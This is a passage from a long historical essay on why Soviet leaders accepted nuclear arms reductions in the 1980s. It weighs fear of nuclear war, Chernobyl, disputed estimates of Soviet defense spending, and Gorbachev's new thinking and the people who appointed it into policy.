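Soviet officers had reasons to dread a nuclear war long before 1983. Official doctrine had Warsaw Pact armies advancing through Europe at 150 kilometers a day. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, a General Staff research group found in studies of 1968 and 1972 that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometers a day, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s the planners understood that a nuclear war in Europe would wipe out the Pact's advantage in conventional forces.

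These studies support the view that fear of nuclear war was widespread and well informed, but they weaken the claim that a crisis triggered the rethinking. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that rising tension from 1979 to the end of 1983 kept this analysis confined to the planners, and that it influenced policy only when Gorbachev came to power. If they are right, the crisis delayed the rethinking that Suri says it started.

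Soviet politicians had come to a similar view. Brezhnev said in a speech at Tula in January 1977 that the Soviet Union did not seek military superiority. Legro (1989), in *Soviet crisis decision-making and the Gorbachev reforms*, describes how this position developed into an official denial that anyone could win a nuclear war and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Gorbachev and Reagan declared at Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought." The Politburo had agreed on this since the 1970s, according to a historian's essay in the magazine Boston Review, though one of Reagan's advisers took the declaration for a major Soviet reversal. During those same years the Politburo deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles, so knowing that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe clearly wasn't enough to make Soviet leaders disarm.

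Gorbachev's fear seems to have been more personal. In a 1994 interview he described a drill in which officers told him that missiles were flying toward the country and that he had to decide whether to retaliate. He recalled answering, "I will not press the button even for training purposes." He also said that fellow reformers in the Politburo came to him in shock after seeing the nuclear documents they would have to sign. This is a flattering story he told about himself years later, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it fits his behavior in office, where he showed much more interest in getting rid of missiles than in their details.

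The Pershing II caused a more specific fear, that the United States could destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack. Soviet satellites gave at most 25 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, but a Pershing II from West Germany would arrive in well under 15. A false alarm like Petrov's would leave even less time to notice the mistake. American specialists insisted that the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but Soviet leaders did not believe them. According to a CIA report obtained by the National Security Archive, the missile also gave Moscow another reason to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

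This is the kind of fear that best explains the INF Treaty. The Pershing IIs arrived after the Able Archer exercise and stayed until the treaty removed them, so the fear did not depend on memories of the exercise. In the summer of 1986 a group of Soviet military experts reported on the danger and proposed trading all the SS-20s for all the Pershings. The military establishment objected, but Gorbachev backed the experts. One observer quoted in the *Boston Review* essay dates the practical work of nuclear reductions from this decision. But NATO had deployed the Pershings, so crediting this fear with the treaty also concedes a good deal to the American-pressure explanation.

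### Chernobyl

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 frightened Soviet leaders independently of anything the United States did. The government had to mobilize troops and resettle whole districts on a scale that reminded senior officials of the Second World War. Shevardnadze later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes." Gorbachev soon tried out a new argument on former president Richard Nixon, who was visiting Moscow. He said that even a country far behind in the arms race could set off its weapons on its own territory and the fallout would slowly kill the enemy too, which, if true, made a lead in the race worthless.

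Soviet policy moved faster after the Chernobyl accident. The *Boston Review* essay credits the accident with Gorbachev's decision to seek a breakthrough in arms control. Later in 1986, at the Stockholm talks on military confidence-building, Moscow accepted on-site inspection of conventional forces for the first time. That concession fits the lesson of Chernobyl fairly well, because the disaster had discredited official secrecy as well as nuclear technology.

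Chernobyl can't have started the process, though. Gorbachev had already announced his plan to abolish nuclear weapons in January, and in March he had suggested to the Politburo that they "just stop being afraid of the SDI". He also deliberately used the accident to undermine the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. A leader who wanted more weapons could have treated it only as a failure of reactor design.

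Leaders may learn more about nuclear danger from an accident than from a confrontation. In a confrontation, each side can blame the other for the danger and conclude that it needs to be stronger, but the Soviet Union had no enemy to blame for Chernobyl.

### Do the dates fit?

Moscow first responded to the tension of 1983 by abandoning the Geneva talks. Its negotiators left twelve days after Able Archer ended, and the State Department's historians attribute the walkout to the arrival of the American missiles. If fear of the Pershing II guided Soviet policy, leaving was a strange choice, because the talks were the most obvious way to get the missile removed. Wounded prestige probably explains the walkout better, since Soviet officials had promised their allies that they would stop the deployment and had failed.

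Moscow agreed to return to arms talks under Chernenko, before Gorbachev took power. In late November 1984, the two governments announced that Shultz and Gromyko would meet in January to discuss arms control (Heritage Foundation, *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks*, 1985). The Politburo wanted new talks chiefly because it was worried about the Pershings and SDI, so fear was part of the reason Moscow returned. But Soviet negotiators went back without offering the large concessions that later made a treaty possible.

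Those concessions came in 1986 and 1987, while relations were improving. Savranskaya and Blanton find that fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles also settle SDI, and that he had begun to trust the Americans more. If crisis fear had produced the concessions in a simple way, they would have come when fear was high. That was the pattern after the Cuban missile crisis, when the leaders who had lived through it signed a nuclear test ban within ten months.

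Suri says Soviet leaders in 1984 were too ill to respond. This is true of Andropov and Chernenko, but Gromyko and the defense minister, Ustinov, were still running foreign and military policy for most of that year, and they chose not to respond. A better explanation is that a government can't easily make concessions while it feels threatened, because they look like surrender. The *Boston Review* essay supports this to some extent, since it treats the hostile atmosphere of 1985 and 1986 as an obstacle to Gorbachev's change of outlook. On this view, fear gave Soviet leaders a reason to make concessions, but they had to wait for calmer relations before acting on it. That is plausible, but it means fear doesn't explain the timing of the concessions.

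### Slow fear

Fear might also have influenced Soviet policy later, through Gorbachev, who was already near the top in 1983 and so may have carried that year's anxieties into office. Patman (1999), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and the emergence of ‘New Political Thinking’*, dates the rethinking of Soviet foreign policy to late 1982 and argues that Reagan's first term brought the "fears and frustrations" of Soviet modernizers to a head. A Soviet foreign policy editor told him that the old system could have staggered on for another ten years against a less challenging president.

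Patman's modernizers, however, worried most about falling behind the West in technology. That fear is different from fear of nuclear war, and it belongs with the economic explanation or with American pressure. There is little direct evidence that the events of 1983 made anybody in Gorbachev's circle a reformer. The claim that they did is also hard to refute, because a fear that can take effect at any later date will fit almost any sequence of events.

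Fear of nuclear war is harder to accept as the explanation because other people were just as frightened and drew the opposite conclusion. The older Soviet leaders had lived through the German invasion of 1941 and were determined never again to be caught unprepared or with the weaker arsenal, so their fear of war made them want nuclear parity, whatever it took. Akhromeyev and Kornienko understood nuclear war better than Gorbachev did and favored disarmament in their own way, yet both came to oppose his largest concessions. The *Boston Review* essay judges that Gorbachev's reform program, ideas and personality were as important as fear in causing disarmament, "if not more". Gorbachev was ten when the Germans invaded, and fear of war may help explain why he cared so much about nuclear weapons. But it can't explain why he thought the Soviet Union would be safer giving up more of them than the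 Americans had demanded.

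## How heavy was the Soviet defense burden, and who knew?

Economic strain gives a government a reason to scrap weapons whether or not it fears a war. The published Soviet figures on defense spending were useless for judging that strain. For 1980 the government reported 17.1 billion rubles, or 2.8 percent of national output. The economic historian Mark Harrison points out in an article for the Hoover Institution that Soviet shoppers spent more than that on sugar and sweets. The CIA's estimate was 94 billion rubles, about 15 percent of output.

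The gap matters for explaining the treaties because leaders can respond only to a burden they perceive. Harrison doubts that anyone in Moscow knew the total.

### Why the burden was hard to measure

The published Soviet defense figure had some basis in fact. It covered troop upkeep, military construction and pensions, while officials listed weapons purchases and military research under the civilian economy. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, traces the practice to arms control. Moscow proposed mutual cuts in military budgets eight times between 1973 and 1987, and a low, stable published budget made the offers look more sincere.

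Even with the hidden items included, the defense budget would have understated the burden, because officials set Soviet prices and those prices didn't reflect cost. The state subsidized arms factories and their suppliers, so the Defense Ministry paid much less for weapons than they cost to make, and economists called its rubles "heavy." The ministry paid 34.2 billion rubles for weapons in 1988. Dmitri Steinberg, an economist who consulted Soviet statisticians and factory managers in 1990 and 1991, estimated that subsidies covered another 44.7 billion. By his estimate, each ruble the ministry spent bought about 2.3 rubles' worth of weapons.

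Soldiers were cheap too. Conscripts earned 7 rubles a month, or about $12, according to a Soviet spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion*. A budget includes that pay but not what the conscript would have produced in a civilian job. The choice of prices can change the estimated burden considerably. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) put Soviet defense in 1973 at 7 percent of national output in rubles but 10 percent in dollars, partly because soldiers are expensive at American prices. The dollar figures are useful for comparing the size of the Soviet and American military efforts, but the ruble figures are closer to the costs the Politburo faced.

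### The rival estimates

The CIA made its own estimate of Soviet defense spending without relying on the Soviet budget. Its analysts counted the weapons, troops and supplies that American intelligence could detect, multiplied each quantity by a price, and added up the results. The counts were more reliable than the ruble prices. In 1975 the agency thought defense took less than 8 percent of Soviet output. Then information from Soviet sources suggested that spending in 1970 had been about 50 billion rubles, more than twice the CIA's estimate. The agency raised its figures, though it insisted that it had been about to do so anyway.

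The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the White House, put Soviet defense spending at about 14 percent of output in constant prices, roughly where analysts by then believed it had been since 1965. In current prices, the share had risen somewhat, to between 14 and 16 percent. The near-doubling of the CIA's estimate was therefore mostly a correction of an American mistake rather than a sign of a sudden increase in the load on the Soviet economy.

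Outside scholars relied more on Soviet statistics. William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's fiercest critics, took the output of the machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian users seemed to receive, and treated the rest as weapons. This method is risky because a small error in either large number produces a large error in the remainder. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) added portions of other budget items to the official defense budget and arrived at about half the CIA's total.

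American intelligence estimates were still well above the official Soviet figures at the end of the decade. *The Soviet Economy in 1988* (1989), a report by the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, estimated the defense burden at 15 to 17 percent, or 110 to 125 billion rubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*.

The highest estimate comes from a document that may not be genuine. In 1991 or 1992 the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a secret thirteen-page report on Soviet defense spending from 1976 to 1980. It is dated January 1981, although Harrison's abstract places it in 1982. It bears the signature of Boris Konoplev, a party leader from Perm, a center of the arms industry. The report puts 1980 spending at 165.6 billion rubles. To match international definitions, Harrison subtracted construction,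 pensions and rent for foreign bases, which left 138.1 billion, or 22.3 percent of output, close to Germany's 23 percent in 1939.

Harrison published these figures with serious doubts, mainly because they are too neat for a real budget. Upkeep takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total, weapons 25 percent and research 10 percent, and annual spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles three years in a row. Nobody had heard of the commission that supposedly wrote the report, and Konoplev's committee in the Soviet parliament dealt with housing. The report also shows more spending than later official figures, but more than half of the difference is in upkeep and almost none is in weapons, where the subsidies should have hidden the most.

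Harrison scored the document 21 out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, with zero for corroboration. He suspects that Konoplev's staff obtained a true total from the finance ministry and only rough percentages from the military. He may be right, but the total has too little support elsewhere to be a good basis for explaining the treaties.

| Source of the estimate | Year | Billion rubles | Share of national output | Method |
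|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet government | 1980 | 17.1 | 2.8% | Upkeep, construction and pensions only |
| SIPRI | 1980 | 48.7 | 7.9% | Official budget plus portions of other items |
| Steinberg | 1980 | 81.2 | 13.1% | Reconstruction of flows missing from the national accounts |
| CIA | 1980 | 94 | 15.2% | Count of forces multiplied by prices |
| Lee | 1980 | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% | Machinery output left after civilian uses |
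| Konoplev document | 1980 | 138.1 | 22.3% | Unverified Soviet report, adjusted by Harrison |
| CIA and DIA | 1988 | 110–125 | 15–17% | American intelligence estimate |
| Gorbachev | 1989 | 77.3 | 8.4% | Official figure, now with weapons and research |

### A worked example

The figures for both defense spending and national output are open to dispute. The CIA's figure of 94 billion rubles for defense spending in 1980 is 15.2 percent of a gross national product of 619 billion. But the 619 billion includes indirect taxes. Without them, output was worth about 560.8 billion, and defense spending was 16.8 percent of that. Soviet statisticians preferred net material product, a narrower measure that left out many services. It was 454.1 billion, which puts the defense burden at 20.7 percent.

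The ruble total for defense makes an even bigger difference. If output stays at 619 billion rubles, the 48.9 billion that former Soviet officials later gave for 1980 is 7.9 percent of output, while the adjusted Konoplev figure is 22.3 percent. The output figure is also uncertain, because the same officials gave it as 661.9 billion, though Harrison suspects this is a typing error for 619.

Defense spending and national output also have to be valued on the same basis. An estimate that adds subsidies back into weapons prices should value output at cost. If the Konoplev figures are in unsubsidized prices, doing this raises the burden from 22.3 to 24.6 percent. The CIA and DIA range for 1988 implies a national output of about 735 billion rubles, while former Soviet officials put output in 1989 at 924.1 billion. The economy can't have grown that much in a year, so the agencies were probably using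 older prices. Some of the disagreement over percentages is therefore about how to value the whole economy.

### Who had the true figure?

A Soviet military source said that four people knew the real defense budget: the party leader, the prime minister, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Gorbachev remembered it as "two or three". Yuri Masliukov, who ran the government's commission on the arms industry in the mid-1980s, recalled that typing pools were not allowed to copy the summary figures and that authorized officials carried them from hand to hand. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, argues that probably nobody knew, because the subsidies were so numerous and so well concealed that no one could quickly add them up.

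Kataev's papers describe Gorbachev's attempt to publish a figure for the defense burden. In November 1986 the Central Committee resolved to be more open about military activity, which the foreign ministry thought would help Soviet diplomats take the initiative. The Politburo gave the problem to Akhromeyev, together with a deputy head of the KGB and two deputy heads of Gosplan, the state planning agency. By April 1987 they had made no progress.

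Oleg Beliakov, the Central Committee secretary for the arms industry, reported that Gosplan considered it "impermissible" to publish the real budget. He proposed the "artificial formulation of a figure" instead. The figure had to include the 20 billion rubles the government already admitted to and, as a share of output, be "not worse" than in the developed capitalist countries. Harrison thinks Beliakov meant "not lower", because the officials involved expected an honest figure to look too small.

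Kataev considered Akhromeyev the main opponent of disclosure. In Kataev's account, Akhromeyev asked who would believe that the Soviet military budget was so small. He argued that foreigners would conclude that the Soviet claim to equal the United States was a bluff. Defending the number would mean explaining Soviet wages and prices in detail, and countries that bought Soviet weapons would learn how little those weapons cost to make. Akhromeyev even saw a use for the myth of enormous military spending, since it gave the public an excuse for low living standards.

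That summer officials prepared a memo that repeated most of these objections. The intended signers included the defense minister, the foreign minister and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov. The memo proposed admitting that the published budget was incomplete and promising a full one after a reform of prices. In August the Central Committee agreed to wait two or three years, but the price reform never happened. In January 1989 Gorbachev promised to cut the military budget by 14.2 percent, though the government still hadn't revealed how large it was.

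On 30 May 1989 Gorbachev told the new legislature that defense spending was 77.3 billion rubles. The figure satisfied both of Beliakov's conditions, since it included the old 20.2 billion and came to 8.4 percent of output, against 5.9 percent in the United States. An honest but incomplete total could also have met those conditions, so the match doesn't prove that officials made the figure up. CIA analysts called it a "best effort for the present" but thought the true amount might be 130 to 160 billion. Steinberg's upper limit was 133 billion, and Harrison calls the disclosure a "three-fifths truth".

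Akhromeyev told reporters that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending." If he was right, he had not known the true figure in 1987, when he argued that the defense figure was too small to publish. The figure he had seen by then was probably what the ministry paid in heavy rubles.

On 3 November 1988, according to Chernyaev (1988), Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States, and that revealing this would wreck the new foreign policy. He probably meant spending as a share of the economy, because the total he announced seven months later was far below the American one even at the official exchange rate. Twice the American share would be about 12 percent, which is closer to the CIA's estimate than to the figure he announced.

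### Did the burden force Moscow's hand?

Harrison concludes in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths* that this episode reveals more about the burdens of secrecy than about those of military spending. He finds that none of the officials in the dispute thought the military was crushing the economy. He also stresses that the burden had been near 15 percent for years, so it is hard to see why it would suddenly have become intolerable.

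Standard growth theory partly supports Harrison's argument. If a government permanently raises the share of output it spends on defense and consumers pay for it, living standards fall once and then grow as fast as before. If the money comes out of investment, growth slows, but only until the economy has adjusted to a smaller stock of machines and buildings. High defense spending can therefore keep a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. Harrison allows that the Soviet economy may have been too rigid to adjust.

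The officials' silence is weaker evidence than Harrison suggests. They were arguing about how a number would look, not whether the country could afford its army. If they saw only subsidized prices, they would have underestimated the burden, a possibility Harrison accepts. Some of them were also much gloomier in other meetings. *Notes from a Meeting of the Politburo* (Chernyaev, 1988) records Gorbachev saying in June 1988 that matching all of NATO weapon for weapon would mean ration cards and turning the country into a military camp. At the November meeting Ryzhkov, for whom officials had prepared the 1987 memo, said that the five-year plan for 1991–95 would fail without military cuts and that living standards could not rise.

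Ryzhkov's statement is some of the best evidence for the economic explanation, because as prime minister he was responsible for the plan. But the source is again Chernyaev, and Ryzhkov made the statement almost a year after Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev's warning before Reykjavik about a race "beyond our strength" came earlier, but it was more about the cost of a new round, such as an answer to SDI, than the cost of existing forces.

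Ryzhkov said that the government's plans would fail, not that the state was going bankrupt, and this could be true even if the defense burden was steady. Growth had been slowing since the mid-1970s, as the CIA regularly warned in reports reviewed by MacEachin (1996) in *The Record Versus the Charges*. Military procurement took more than a quarter of all machinery, which Gorbachev needed to re-equip civilian industry. In 1985 the CIA expected military modernization to raise defense costs by up to 4 percent a year while the economy grew by perhaps 2 percent. At those rates, a burden of 14 percent of output would reach about 17 percent in ten years. Soviet leaders could reasonably think that the burden was still bearable but would not remain so.

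Short-term economic news explains the concessions poorly. The CIA's *Briefing by the Office of Soviet Analysis to the SSCI* (1987), given to the Senate's intelligence committee, put Soviet growth in 1986 at about 4 percent, the fastest in a decade. Gorbachev stopped asking for compensation for British and French missiles that same year. Industrial output did fall in the first quarter of 1987, but Gorbachev offered a separate INF agreement in February, before the quarter's results were available.

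A heavy defense burden had not led earlier Soviet leaders to change course either. In 1975 CIA analysts observed that the leadership had not acted as though cost were a major factor in its military decisions. Gorbachev's predecessors did not retreat, even though the economic decline that the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth believe forced Moscow to do so was already well under way.

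### What the INF Treaty saved

The treaty saved the Soviet Union very little. At a ratification hearing in February 1988, a Soviet general said it would save more than $80 million, and Akhromeyev said it would free "tens of thousands" of soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*. The hearing seemed designed to reassure people who thought Moscow had conceded too much, so the officers had no reason to understate the savings. Yet $80 million was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the defense budget Gorbachev announced for 1989, which was $119 billion at the official exchange rate. That rate is a poor guide to Soviet costs, but the savings would still look small at a better one.

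The Pentagon expected to avoid $459 million in costs in fiscal 1988 and 1989, partly because it could stop buying missiles, according to the GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. But total Soviet military spending rose by about 3 percent in 1988, according to an American estimate reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*.

The CIA had told the senators in May 1987 to expect something like this. Its analysts judged that an INF agreement would have "at best marginal" effects on Soviet resources, but that Gorbachev saw arms control as his main way of holding down military demands. If a treaty gave him some confidence that American programs would slow, he could refuse his generals and arms manufacturers new investment. The timing mattered because planners would soon begin work on the budget for 1991–95. A first agreement might also lead to larger ones.

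This was an outsider's inference, but Gorbachev's remarks support it. On 8 May 1987, the day of the briefing, he told the Politburo that the Western powers wanted the Soviet Union to keep matching them because this would lead to military "exhaustion", according to an introduction to Chernyaev (1987), *Notes from the Politburo Meeting*. In November 1988 he described the INF Treaty as one of the "little steps" that had not changed the basic situation. He complained that the army was taking the country's best scientists and production resources, and said the main reason for large troop cuts was perestroika, his program of domestic reform.

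The Soviet government's budget for 1990 cut military spending by 8.3 percent and raised social spending, and the finance minister said that better relations with other countries had made the cut possible, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). But the cut came to about $10 billion, while the government's deficit was $192 billion. A Soviet general acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Announce 8% Cut in Military Spending* that the military figures left out the cost of converting arms factories to civilian production.

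## What was new thinking, and where did it come from?

Whether leaders find defense spending bearable depends partly on what they think the weapons are for. By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders were trying to match the military strength of all their likely enemies combined. Nikolai Leonov, a KGB general whom Patman quotes, described the goal as military potential equal to that of "the entire NATO bloc plus China," and thought it impossible. Gorbachev gave up that goal, and new thinking was his argument for doing so.

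Gorbachev held that security had to be mutual, because a frightened opponent would build more weapons and leave both sides worse off. He also held that nuclear war could not serve any political purpose, so Soviet doctrine could no longer rely on Clausewitz's dictum that war continues politics by other means. He did not think the Soviet Union had to match its opponents weapon for weapon. And he put the interests all people share, above all survival, ahead of the class struggle, which in Soviet foreign policy meant the contest between communist and capitalist states.

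Soviet officials called their alternative to matching NATO's forces "reasonable sufficiency." Strict parity would require the Warsaw Pact to add 1,000 tanks if NATO did. Under reasonable sufficiency, it would add none if its existing forces could still defeat an attack. The Soviet Union could also accept asymmetric cuts, giving up more weapons than the other side, because the extra weapons were surplus. In 1984, a private study group under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had already proposed a sufficient nuclear force of only about 500 mobile missiles for each superpower.

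The doctrine was weak because it left "sufficient" open to interpretation. Snyder's *The Gorbachev Revolution* (1988) found that the civilians who favored a defensive strategy wanted forces unable to attack. Military officers accepted the language but insisted on being able to launch a vigorous counteroffensive, and saw no need to restructure the Warsaw Pact's forces. An army that can counterattack across Germany can also invade it, so the doctrine did not by itself require any reduction in tanks.

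### From the Party Congress to the Foreign Ministry

Gorbachev introduced some of these ideas at the Communist Party's 27th Congress in February 1986. According to Tribune's *Summary of the political report of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986), he called nuclear war "totally unacceptable" and said no state or group of states could solve global problems alone. But he also blamed the arms race on "imperialist" ruling circles and said future relations with the West would depend on the "correlation of forces," the old Soviet term for the balance of power between the two camps.

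Gorbachev went further on 28 May, at a closed meeting of diplomats. The text of his remarks, *У переломной черты* ("At the Turning Point") (Gorbachev, 1986), came out only years later. In it, he called world war an absolute evil that nobody could win, and said the same of the arms race. He argued that nobody could think about the future of the class struggle while ignoring the threat of nuclear war, and that the country had to learn to spend no more on defense than necessary. Other states had interests of their own, he said, and a state that pursued only its own interests made normal relations impossible. He complained that some negotiations had dragged on for decades, which he called "complete hibernation," and warned his diplomats against being so stubborn that foreigners called them "Mister Nyet."

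The historian writing in Boston Review concludes from this speech that Gorbachev no longer saw nuclear parity as the crucial guarantee of peace, but the text is more ambiguous. Gorbachev told the diplomats not to get lost in arithmetic, then said in the next sentence that strategic parity was at stake. He also argued that Washington feared détente because it would free resources for socialism's growth and so increase socialism's strategic potential. These remarks are consistent with wanting either to stop competing or to compete at lower cost.

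That November, in *Из выступления М.С. Горбачева на рабочей встрече руководителей коммунистических и рабочих партий*, Gorbachev (1986) told allied party leaders that peace served the class interests of socialism and made things harder for imperialism. He may have used this language to persuade them. But he had also mixed old and new ideas in the closed May speech, so he probably still believed much of both.

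Gorbachev first openly set "all human interests" against class interests, and denied that peaceful coexistence was a form of class struggle, in his 1987 book, *Perestroika and New Thinking*. By then he had stopped asking for compensation for the British and French missiles and had offered a separate INF agreement. The finished doctrine therefore can't have produced those concessions, though parts of it may have. In a 2021 retrospective essay, also titled *Perestroika and New Thinking*, he called the priority of common human interests the core of new thinking, which describes his later views better than his early ones.

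### Where the ideas came from

Almost none of these ideas were original. In the retrospective, Gorbachev traced new thinking to Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, the antiwar movements of the 1950s and 1960s, and the "common security" proposed by an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Most of these sources are Western, and he did not mention the Soviet officials who had been working on similar ideas for years.

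Those officials are central to *Russia and the Idea of the West*, by the American political scientist Robert English. He attributes new thinking to a generation of intellectuals who came of age around Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in 1956, got to know Western books and colleagues, and began to see their country as part of a wider civilization rather than a besieged fortress. Many found jobs in research institutes or on the party's international staff. They turned their ideas into policy by advising officials, drafting speeches and surviving until a leader wanted those ideas.

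Patman gives some evidence for this. In the 1970s several future reformers, including Georgy Arbatov and Shakhnazarov, belonged to a circle around Andropov. In May 1984 Shakhnazarov published an article arguing that no political goal could justify means liable to lead to nuclear war. The slogan was also in print before Gorbachev took power. Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, co-wrote a book called *New Thinking in the Nuclear Age* in 1984.

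But these people had been close to power for a decade without changing policy. Arbatov and the economist Oleg Bogomolov reportedly warned that the United States would not accept the SS-20s or the invasion of Afghanistan, and nobody listened. Arbatov also said that he had no advance knowledge of the SS-20 deployment, so he must have given the SS-20 warning after it began or misremembered it in his own favor. English can explain why a ready-made alternative existed in 1985, but not why a leader adopted it.

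Matthew Evangelista, another American political scientist, emphasizes contacts between Soviet and Western scientists who favored disarmament. His *The paradox of state strength* (1995) finds that they had considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defense. Their influence came through access to Gorbachev, who brought Velikhov, the space scientist Roald Sagdeev and Arbatov into his inner group of advisers after the Geneva summit in November 1985. They could then put foreign colleagues' arguments to him directly.

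Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and kept the moratorium until early 1987, although the United States continued testing. In July 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, according to *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026). Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in these contacts, recalls that he and a colleague discussed missile defense with the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in Sakharov's Moscow apartment one evening in February 1987. The KGB recorded the conversation and translated it for Gorbachev.

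The moratorium is Evangelista's best case, because a government interested only in its military position would have resumed testing much sooner. But the moratorium was partly propaganda, and none of the three treaties dealt with testing. The scientists influenced the treaties more indirectly, by making foreign monitoring on Soviet soil seem normal and by giving Gorbachev technical arguments that did not come from the General Staff.

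### Why Gorbachev adopted them

Janice Stein, a Canadian political scientist, explains Gorbachev's conversion as learning by trial. In the title of her 1994 article, she called him an "uncommitted thinker and motivated learner." He was uncommitted because he had made his career in agriculture and had no settled theory of nuclear strategy to defend, and motivated because domestic reform required a way out of the arms race. He tried things, watched how the Americans responded, and revised his views. On this account, an idea became policy because an experiment had worked or an older approach had failed.

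Gorbachev's ignorance is well documented. According to a minister quoted in Boston Review, he asked at a 1987 meeting on SDI whether Reagan was right to wonder if missiles could be called back after launch. Foreign leaders also told him things that his own officials did not. In July 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, told him that Reagan had common sense and that American politics was not "set in stone." The doctrine hardened gradually between early 1986 and late 1987, which also suggests that he was working out his views as he went along.

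But learning doesn't explain which lesson a person draws. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan "appears to be a liar." Many leaders would have concluded that further offers were pointless. Gorbachev called the meeting a breakthrough and made a larger offer a few months later. He seems to have strongly wanted the experiment to succeed from the start, and Stein's account depends heavily on that desire.

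Patman traces the stimulus for new thinking to Washington. During the détente of the 1970s, Soviet conservatives could point to American defeat in Vietnam, high oil prices and new allies in the Third World as proof that their policy was working. By 1983 they had no recent successes. Reformers could argue that the Soviet intervention in Angola, the SS-20s and the invasion of Afghanistan had helped elect Reagan, and that answering him with more weapons would make things worse. On this view, Reagan's pressure helped the reformers by discrediting the people in charge.

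This mechanism is plausible, but Patman's own evidence shows that pressure first helped the opponents of new thinking. Yakovlev, later one of Gorbachev's closest allies, recalled that every harsh Western statement damaged the economy because the military received more money in response. Much of the testimony also comes from 1990s interviews with people who had won the argument and knew how events had turned out. And Soviet officials could see from the pressure that the old policy was failing without concluding that mutual security should replace it. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, saw the same American buildup and wanted higher military spending.

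### The power of appointment

Archie Brown, a British historian of Soviet politics, gives more weight to the office Gorbachev held. In *The Gorbachev Factor* he argues that Gorbachev "encouraged and (in important respects) initiated fundamental rethinking." A general secretary could choose who ran foreign policy. His appointees then controlled the drafts, the instructions to negotiators and the limits of public debate, so an idea could become policy when its supporter got the right job.

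Gorbachev made the most important of these appointments within a year. In July 1985 he replaced Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, with Shevardnadze, the party leader in Georgia, who had almost no diplomatic experience. Shevardnadze had reportedly told him on holiday in 1984 that "everything is rotten." Yakovlev was ambassador to Canada when Gorbachev visited in 1983, and the two had agreed that the Soviet Union was heading for collapse. Gorbachev helped him become head of a major foreign policy institute in Moscow, and early in 1986 made him a Central Committee secretary responsible for ideology. Chernyaev became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant that February.

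The Party Congress that month brought the greatest leadership turnover of any congress since Khrushchev, according to CIA's *The 27th CPSU Congress* (1986), which found no decisive break with the past yet. Boris Ponomarev, who had run the Central Committee's international department for three decades, complained in private about new thinking: "Let the Americans change their thinking." In March Gorbachev replaced him with Dobrynin.

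Brown best explains how the ideas took effect, because he identifies what changed between 1984, when reformers could publish articles, and 1986, when they could write Soviet positions. Patman objects, fairly, that a narrow Politburo majority had picked Gorbachev precisely because it wanted some reform, but few of those voters wanted unequal cuts. Conservatives such as Gromyko and Yegor Ligachev supported nuclear disarmament in general, and the new appointees mattered most when the terms became unequal.

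A handful of converts could accomplish this because the Soviet state was so centralized. Gorbachev did not need a legislature to approve his change of mind, and at first he faced no serious organized opposition to disarmament. The paradox in Evangelista's title is that reform-minded scientists had few ways to reach power before 1989, but if they persuaded the leader, the whole government followed. After 1989 they could campaign freely but achieved less, because they had to compete with everyone else.

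But centralization had also let a few men start the confrontation over the SS-20 missiles as easily as a few others later ended it. Kornienko said that even he had no advance word of the missiles' deployment in 1977. Gorbachev wrote that radical change could start only from above, but he insisted that he never decided alone and that the agencies argued over every negotiating position.

### How reform and disarmament helped each other

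In May 1986 Gorbachev told his diplomats that foreign policy must do everything possible to loosen the grip of defense spending. He made the same argument to the legislature three years later, saying that perestroika would have been impossible under the old foreign policy, in a speech translated in the United Nations' *On the major directions of the domestic and foreign policy* (1989).

The connection was political as well as financial. Snyder argued that the institutions Stalin had built to industrialize a threatened country, the militant party and the command economy, had outlived their purpose and stayed in power by exaggerating the foreign threat. If the threat shrank, the arms industry and the party apparatus would find it harder to claim the best engineers and materials. Lower international tension would also let Gorbachev open the economy to trade and would strengthen the educated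 professionals who were his main supporters.

Domestic reform in turn made Gorbachev's disarmament offers more believable abroad. Late in 1986 he allowed Sakharov to return from internal exile, and in February 1987 he asked an international peace forum in Moscow to support both Soviet reform and disarmament. Chernyaev later said that disarmament began as a way to secure a quiet environment for perestroika but drove it from the end of 1986 onward.

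The failure of either policy could therefore undermine the other. Snyder warned in 1988 that Washington could discredit new thinking within the Soviet Union if it did not respond to Soviet concessions. He also thought that very aggressive American competition might push the reforms in a militarized direction.

### Was new thinking an excuse for retreat?

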